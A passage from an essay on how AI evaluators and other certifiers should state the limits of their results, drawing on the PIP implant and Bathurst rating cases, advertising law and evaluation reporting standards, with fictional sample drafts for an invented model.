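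The court largely accepted TÜV Rheinland's account of what a notified body normally does, but it held that a certifier of procedures may leave the product unexamined only as long as nothing suggests that the product is defective. It did not decide whether TÜV Rheinland owed Schmitt anything.

French courts then had to decide whether there had been such evidence. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that the appeal court accepted claims from 13,456 current or former wearers of the implants. The court rejected another 6,205 because the women's documents did not establish that they had the model TÜV Rheinland had certified. Who could rely on the certificate in court therefore depended on exactly which product it covered.

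The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, reports that in 2004 PIP made about 20,000 implants of the certified model but bought none of the approved gel. PIP hid its purchases of unapproved gel but did not falsify its records for the approved gel, and TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department. The court agreed that the mismatch between production and purchases was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have uncovered the substitution, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming.

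The Cour de cassation therefore upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties of control, caution and vigilance. It overturned the order to compensate everyone because the appeal court had contradicted itself, blaming the breach for certified implants sold from April 2001 although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the anomaly in November 2004. The case went to another appeal court, in Lyon. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2026) reports that in two later rulings from 2024, French judges again held that the certifier could be liable for inspections it should have carried out.

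The courts in the PIP and *Bathurst* cases distinguished between limiting what a conclusion covers and excusing careless work. TÜV Rheinland did not have to promise that the implants were safe, and S&P did not have to promise that the notes would pay, but each was responsible for doing its own job with care. These rulings concern medical devices and ratings, and no court has to apply them to AI evaluations. But an evaluator who found records of a model's misconduct and ignored them would be unwise to rely on a disclaimer that the evaluation covered only the test results.

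### Whether readers take notice

S&P's disclaimers evidently did not deter the councils in New South Wales from buying the notes. The judge, Jagot, found that the AAA rating was a decisive consideration for every council, along with the involvement of the firm that sold them the notes. The rating was also decisive for that firm, which was itself a finance business. Jagot rejected S&P and ABN Amro's argument that the buyers had been careless.

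The buyers may have read the disclaimers. A council could have believed that a rating was not a guarantee and still reasonably thought that the best available expert considered default very unlikely. The councils had no practical way to check the modelling themselves. A few other potential investors asked whether S&P had allowed for the cost of downgrades among the companies in the indices, which it had not. ABN Amro decided not to pass the question on because it might open "a can of worms".

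Some disclaimers fail because readers do not notice them. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com*, an American company had mailed people cheques for $3.50. Small print on the back said that anyone who cashed the cheque agreed to pay a monthly fee for internet access. The company billed about 225,000 individuals and small businesses, and fewer than 1% of them ever logged on. An appeal court concluded in 2006 that most had not realized they were buying anything. The mailing gave people little reason to look for a contract, so the case does not show how often people overlook a caveat in an ordinary report.

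Even a prominent and compulsory disclaimer can have little effect. Makers of dietary supplements in the United States who claim that a product supports some function of the body must add that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated the claim, and that the product is not intended to treat or prevent any disease. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed the research on this disclaimer in *Health Affairs* in 2015 and concluded that it does not reliably communicate its intended message. Supplement labels are written for shoppers, though, and a government department that commissions an AI evaluation should read more carefully than they do.

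Accountants have long worried about a related problem, which they call the audit expectation gap: the difference between what the public expects from an audit and what auditors deliver. A standard audit gives reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no serious misstatement. Many people expect it to detect any fraud or to show that the company is financially healthy. Researchers usually divide the gap into three parts, and the PIP case can illustrate each:

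- Unreasonable expectations. A patient might have assumed that somebody tested every implant, which no certifier could do without destroying them.
- Inadequate standards. She might also have expected occasional surprise visits. These were feasible, but the directive did not generally require them.
- Inadequate performance. She could certainly expect auditors to act on an obvious anomaly in the purchasing records, and they did not.

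A disclaimer can close only the first part of the gap, by correcting a misunderstanding such as the belief that certification includes a test of every implant. Closing the other two parts requires stricter rules and better auditors. A publisher who adds more disclaimers instead lowers the public's expectations without improving the service.

Disclaimers on AI evaluations also have no effect on readers who never see them. Suppose 200 people read an evaluation and 10,000 others read a news story that mentions only its main result. Even if all 200 heed every caveat, 98% of the audience has not had the chance to. Readers of InvestmentNews's story about the OECD's job index, for example, were not shown the index's caveats.

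### Small print and the overall impression

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, judges an advertisement by its "net impression", meaning what reasonable consumers would take away from the whole, including the headline, pictures, layout and omissions. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead them about something that matters to their decisions. True statements in small print do not make up for a false overall impression, and the seller need not have intended to deceive. In one case, a court held that a mailing of $3.50 cheques was deceptive even though the back of each cheque accurately described the contract.

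Australian law works in a similar way. The supermarket chain Coles advertised bread as "Baked Today, Sold Today" when its suppliers had partly baked and frozen it elsewhere and its shops had finished the baking. The Federal Court of Australia recounts that the judge found the phrase misleading, even though the last stage of baking did happen that day. Coles paid a penalty of A$2.5 million. The judge did not object to the name "Coles Bakery", which shows that the court was assessing the impression each phrase gave.

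Suppose that government experts spend one week testing an AI model, and test only its hacking ability. The company then advertises the model as "independently tested by government experts before release" and adds in small print that the experts did not certify it. Every word might be true, but reasonable customers could still conclude that the government had found the model safe in general. Under the net impression rule, the small print would probably not correct that impression. The company could correct it by changing the main claim, for example to "government experts tested its hacking ability for one week".

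The rule applies to sellers, so it concerns the company that quotes an evaluation more than the institute that conducted it. A caveat can make the main claim more accurate by limiting what readers should infer from it. If the caveat contradicts the claim instead, readers are left with two incompatible messages, and the seller can expect most of them to remember the more prominent one.

### Empty ritual or honest science

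Critics of disclaimers can make a strong case from this record:

1. A disclaimer changes what readers conclude only if they see it, understand it and apply it.
2. Many readers do not, and publishers know this.
3. Some publishers also benefit when readers rely on the headline.
4. Such publishers therefore do not write disclaimers to change what readers conclude, but to protect themselves.

The argument is strongest against publishers like S&P. In *Bathurst* the court observed that the business of rating complex products depends on investors believing that a rating is the best independent evidence of risk. An agency that makes its money from this belief cannot convincingly ask investors to disregard its ratings.

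Standard wording makes disclaimers even less useful. If an agency attaches the same disclaimer to every rating, it can't help readers tell whether a particular analysis was careful or careless. Someone who has read it on fifty reports is therefore rational to skip it on the fifty-first. Readers can still learn from it what kind of statement a rating is, but only the first time they read it.

But the conclusion does not follow for every publisher, because the third premise is often false. METR gained little from admitting that it could not find the upper limit of Claude Mythos 5's abilities. A disclaimer can also be useful when only a few readers heed it, if they are people such as reporters and rival researchers, who can correct a claim for a much larger audience. Anyone who checked Huang's announcement against ARC Prize's own post could find the denial there.

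The case for disclaimers is that most scientific results are partial, and researchers would publish less, or wait until they were certain, if they had to answer for every conclusion people might draw from their work. The American ratings episode supports this, since the agencies withdrew their consent as soon as liability rose. Delay would be harmful in AI safety. If a model can sometimes break into well-defended software, it is useful to know that in the week the model is released, even if nobody yet knows how often it succeeds.

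This defence assumes that the work behind the result was sound, which a disclaimer cannot establish. S&P could have made the same defence, since a rating is also an uncertain forecast that investors want quickly, but that would not have explained why S&P took a crucial number from the seller of the product. The defence also covers only the inferences that a publisher actually discourages. An institute that calls its results provisional in the report and conclusive in a press release can no longer use it.

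A disclaimer is most likely to be honest when it states something specific to the result, when the publisher does not profit from readers who ignore it, and when it is consistent with the use the publisher proposes for the result. The third condition is difficult for government institutes because they want ministers and developers to act on their evaluations. They can meet it by asking people to rely on an evaluation for one purpose but not another.

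## How to write a statement of limits

An institute that wants people to rely on an evaluation for some purposes and not others has to tell them which purposes it means. It can do this in a statement of limits, a short passage that it publishes with the result. Each of the following ten elements prevents a misreading that people have already made or could easily make:

1. Object. Name the model version, the harness, the settings and the tools. As Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed, a score can depend heavily on the set-up.
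2. Tasks. State how many tasks there were, where they came from and how the testers chose them. A score on the hardest tenth of a test means something different from a score on a random tenth.
3. Scoring and comparison. Explain what earned a mark, who or what did the grading, and which people took the same test. "Above the human average" could refer to novices or to specialists.
4. Effort. Give the time, the number of attempts, and the prompts and tools that the testers tried. Failure in one afternoon is weaker evidence of inability than failure in six weeks.
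5. Uncertainty. Give a range as well as a score, and explain which sources of error the range covers.
6. Supported inference. Write down the broadest conclusion that the evidence justifies, so that readers don't have to guess it.
7. Nearest unsupported inference. Name the next conclusion that readers are likely to draw and that the evidence does not justify.
8. Uses. Name the decisions that the result can inform, and any obvious decision that it can't.
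9. Responsibility and interests. State who chose the test, ran it and interpreted the result, who paid, and who could have blocked publication. Aguilera Briones's governance audit asks similar questions about definitions of AGI.
10. Expiry. Give a date or an event, such as a model update or a leak of the questions, after which nobody should rely on the result.

Elements 1 to 4 state in plain words the information that the mathematical account of AGI as a relation requires. The remaining elements concern how people use the score.

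### Finding the nearest unsupported inference

Writers often deny a conclusion that is too far from the test result. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to find a closer one to deny. In its framework, validity is a property of the claim someone bases on a score, not of the test itself, and claims further from what was measured need stronger evidence.

Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions that experts wrote in biology, physics and chemistry. They consider three claims that someone might base on a high score:

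- AI systems can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences.
- They can accurately answer graduate-level questions in specialized scientific fields.
- They have general reasoning abilities that can transfer beyond current human specialization.

The first claim is close to what GPQA measures, though Salaudeen and colleagues would still check whether the questions neglect important topics. The second drops the multiple-choice format and adds other sciences, so it is a good candidate for the nearest unsupported inference. A disclaimer that denied only general reasoning would be true, but readers could still assume the second claim. A company is more likely to act on that claim, by giving the model its chemists' open-ended questions.

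"This is not AGI" is an incomplete limit because it doesn't identify the kinds of problem that a test leaves out. ARC Prize gave readers this information when it pointed out that its games have deterministic rules and definite goals.

An inference can lack support because testers found evidence against it or because nobody looked. Reynolds recommends marking each inference that extends a test result as supported, defeated or unresolved, and naming the limit in each case. A buyer can then pay for another test if the inference is unresolved, but should probably look for another product if it is defeated.

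Testers can also decide what a score will mean before they see it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, gives an example. The testers register in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting, because novices score 60% and the test is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and would call for further testing. Registering this makes it hard for the testers or the developer to reinterpret the score to suit the result.

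### What published guidance asks for

STREAM has 28 criteria, which McCaslin and colleagues refined with feedback from 23 experts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) has since compared recent model reports with it. Several other publications specify what evaluators should disclose. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice and presents a system that combines existing records of models, benchmarks and results. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a government blog post, proposes a minimum list. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) contains draft templates for NIST, which intends them to become a proposal for an international standard.

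The table compares these publications with the ten elements. A dash means that the guidance has no specific item for that element.

| Element | Salaudeen and colleagues | McCaslin and colleagues | Reuel and colleagues | ISED Canada | Amironesei and Dunietz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | — | Version and active safeguards | Model and settings | Version and settings | Model, but not the whole system |
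| Tasks | Coverage of the subject | Number, type and selection | Benchmark and subset | Contents and age | Recommended |
| Scoring and human baseline | Comparison with an outside standard | Both | Both | Scoring | Scoring recommended |
| Effort | — | Elicitation methods | Prompt and generation settings | Test protocol | — |
| Uncertainty | — | Range and number of runs | Differences between runs | Confidence interval | Optional |
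| Supported inference | Central | Conclusions tied to evidence | Ability tested | Purpose and context | Intended use tested |
| Nearest unsupported inference | Comparison of broader claims | Major limitations | Benchmark limitations | Where results may not generalize | Unsuitable uses, optional |
| Uses | Consequences of use | Risk judgement | Goals and later use | Contexts the result should inform | Intended use |
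| Responsibility and interests | — | Disagreements, but not interests | Developer or outsider | Conflicts of interest | Outside evaluation, optional |
| Expiry | — | — | Voluntary note on whether model or benchmark is current | — | Date of the document's last update |

Salaudeen and colleagues provide a method for judging claims rather than a form to fill in. In all the other publications, testers are asked what they tested and how they scored it. This agreement is less independent than it looks, because Anka Reuel co-wrote two of the publications, and ISED Canada describes its advice as consistent with NIST's draft on benchmark tests and with the document that the government institutes' network published in July.

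The most obvious omission is that none of the five sets a point at which a result expires. The Box Commons found a similar gap in NIST's draft on benchmark tests, which it said had no guidance on when to repeat an evaluation. It also objected that the draft's advice on reporting "qualified claims" was written for technical readers, although insurers and other non-specialists now use the results.

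Amironesei and Dunietz leave whole systems out of their templates because NIST considers documentation at that level less mature. This is a serious gap for AI agents, because a developer could follow the template without mentioning a harness that had raised the score by more than 30 points. The basic model template requires only one of its eight main fields, the information that identifies the model. A more detailed default profile recommends reporting evaluations but leaves uncertainty and out-of-scope uses optional. Amironesei and Dunietz made the templates flexible to suit many organizations. Anyone may write a stricter profile, so a government buyer could require its suppliers to report both uncertainty and out-of-scope uses.

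Some of the best advice concerns what testers do before they write anything. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks testers to define in advance what they are measuring and to acknowledge what they exclude, because a precise definition limits the claims they can make afterwards. If they adjust prompts between runs, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. If an AI model does the grading, they should compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample. Caban proposes requiring closer agreement between graders as the stakes rise. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the minimum would be 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may deploy a system.

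Current practice falls well short of the guidance. Reuel and colleagues applied their system to about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. For the typical benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for was present. Some details may have been in the original reports but lost when others compiled the records, so these figures may overstate how careless evaluators are. Readers who rely on such records still face these gaps. In 98.2% of cases, only one organization had reported a given model's result on a given benchmark, so readers had no second result to compare.

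McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer can meet their reporting standard with a highly flawed evaluation, as long as the report lets outsiders find the flaws.

### One score, three drafts

The model, test and testers in the following sample drafts are fictional. The score and its range come from ISED Canada's example of a confidence interval.

Illustration 1, a bare claim:

> Larch 2 scored 83% on the Graduate Reasoning Test, beating human experts.

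Illustration 2, the same claim with a boilerplate disclaimer:

> Larch 2 scored 83% on the Graduate Reasoning Test, beating human experts. This is not a certification.

Illustration 3, a full statement:

> Larch 2 correctly answered 83 of 100 multiple-choice questions in graduate biology, physics and chemistry (95% interval: 74–89%). We expect it to do about as well on similar questions. We did not test open-ended questions or laboratory work, and the result does not show general intelligence. We tested the version of 2 March through the developer's public interface, at its highest reasoning setting, with a calculator but no internet access and one attempt at each question. We chose its prompt from three that we had tried on other questions, and a better one might raise the score. We drew the questions at random from the 1,200 in the Graduate Reasoning Test, which 30 university teachers wrote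 and keep private. On the same questions, 25 doctoral students working in their own subjects averaged 65% (60–70%). We did not test established scientists. The result can help a buyer decide which models to try, but it cannot replace a trial on the buyer's own work. We have not approved or certified the model for any use. We chose the test and drew these conclusions. The developer paid us a fixed fee and saw this text before publication, but could not change or block it. The result lapses on 31 December, or earlier if the developer changes the model or the questions leak.

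| Wrong reading | Bare claim | Boilerplate | Full statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official body has certified the model | Possible | Blocked | Blocked by the uses |
| The model has general intelligence | Possible | Possible | Blocked by the unsupported inference |
| It knows more than established scientists | Encouraged | Encouraged | Blocked by the human baseline |
| A rival that scored 87% is clearly better | Possible | Possible | Blocked by the range |
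| Any product built on the model will do as well | Possible | Possible | Blocked by the object |
| The model can't do better than 83% | Possible | Possible | Blocked by the effort |
| Next year's version will have the same score | Possible | Possible | Blocked by the expiry |

The boilerplate sentence prevents only one of the seven misreadings. It also doesn't correct the worst mistake, which is describing doctoral students as "human experts."

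The range matters when comparing the model with its rival, which scored 87%. Suppose the rival got the same 83 questions right, plus four more. If the two models were equally good, all four differences would still favour the same model one time in eight. The range accounts for luck in which questions the testers drew, but not for the possibility that the teachers who wrote them neglected an important part of chemistry.

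### Placement and wording

The first paragraph of the full statement has fewer than 50 words and gives the score, its range, the inference the score supports and the nearest inference it does not support. A journalist who copies only that paragraph will still have an accurate account. People often share charts without the text, so the range and a description of the human baseline belong on the chart.

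Testers should state essential limits in their own report rather than refer readers to another document. Under STREAM, a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. McCaslin and colleagues want the model report to gather the evidence so that readers do not miss anything important.

Levels and verdicts are harder to protect from misreading than scores because they are so short. Uuk and colleagues called loss of control over AI "weakly plausible" on current evidence. They explain in their abstract that "plausibility" refers to the strength and direction of the evidence, not to an estimate of probability. In their summary, they add that the verdict does not mean the risk is unlikely and that it covers systems available up to mid-2025. These caveats are very well placed, but the label undermines them because most people use "plausible" to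 talk about how likely something is. "Weak evidence for" would have needed less explanation.

The shortest phrase that someone is likely to quote from a label should be true by itself. "Level 3" fails this test because it omits the scale, the ability and the date. The OECD could have written that the best language models of November 2024 "met most of level 3 of 5 for language, but still invented facts". A writer could still cut that down to "level 3", but the whole phrase makes a better sentence, which gives writers some reason to keep it.

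The name "Graduate Reasoning Test" suggests that a high score shows reasoning, so the full statement describes the questions before it names the test. Broad names can also hide which part of a test a score covers. For example, Reuel and colleagues trace a reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" to GPT-5's accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a version of that test. Their system links each score to the exact benchmark, subset and scoring rule behind it.

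### Objections

Many people will not read a statement as long as the third draft, and studies of supplement labels suggest that even a short, compulsory warning can fail. Publishers can reduce the problem by giving each audience only the detail it needs. Reuel and colleagues provide separate views for researchers and policy makers. Amironesei and Dunietz suggest documents that reveal more detail as the reader asks for it, though they warn that extra versions take more work to maintain. The best way to deal with unread or ineffective statements is probably to test them with the intended audience, as their draft recommends. An institute could show its summary to 30 civil servants and ask them whether Larch 2 could run a laboratory. If ten answered yes, the summary would need rewriting, even if it was complete.

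Constant hedging can also hide a real finding. If every sentence contains "may" or "could", readers cannot tell a serious doubt from a habit. Stating a specific limit lets the writer report the finding without hedging. For example, "Larch 2 answered 83 questions correctly" needs no "may". Testers should report a dangerous ability just as plainly once a model has demonstrated it. Relatedly, Salaudeen and colleagues argue that an imperfect test can still support a narrow claim. Testers should also leave out limits that apply to every test, such as imperfect sampling, unless their readers are unlikely to know them.

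The most serious objection is that an institute could list limits to escape responsibility for its work. To guard against this, it should pair each limit with something that it does stand behind:

- "We tested only 100 questions" goes with "we drew them at random, checked the marking and will publish any correction".
- "We do not decide whether the developer releases the model" goes with "we will object publicly if the developer presents this result as our approval".
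- "We cannot publish the questions, because they could help someone build a weapon" goes with a statement from an independent body that has examined them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend such statements when safety requires secrecy.
- "The developer supplied the usage records" goes with an account of which records the testers checked, and how.

Pairing also makes it harder to use a limit as an excuse for not doing the work. If Standard & Poor's had been required to state which of its figures it vouched for, it would have found it harder to rely on one it had not checked.
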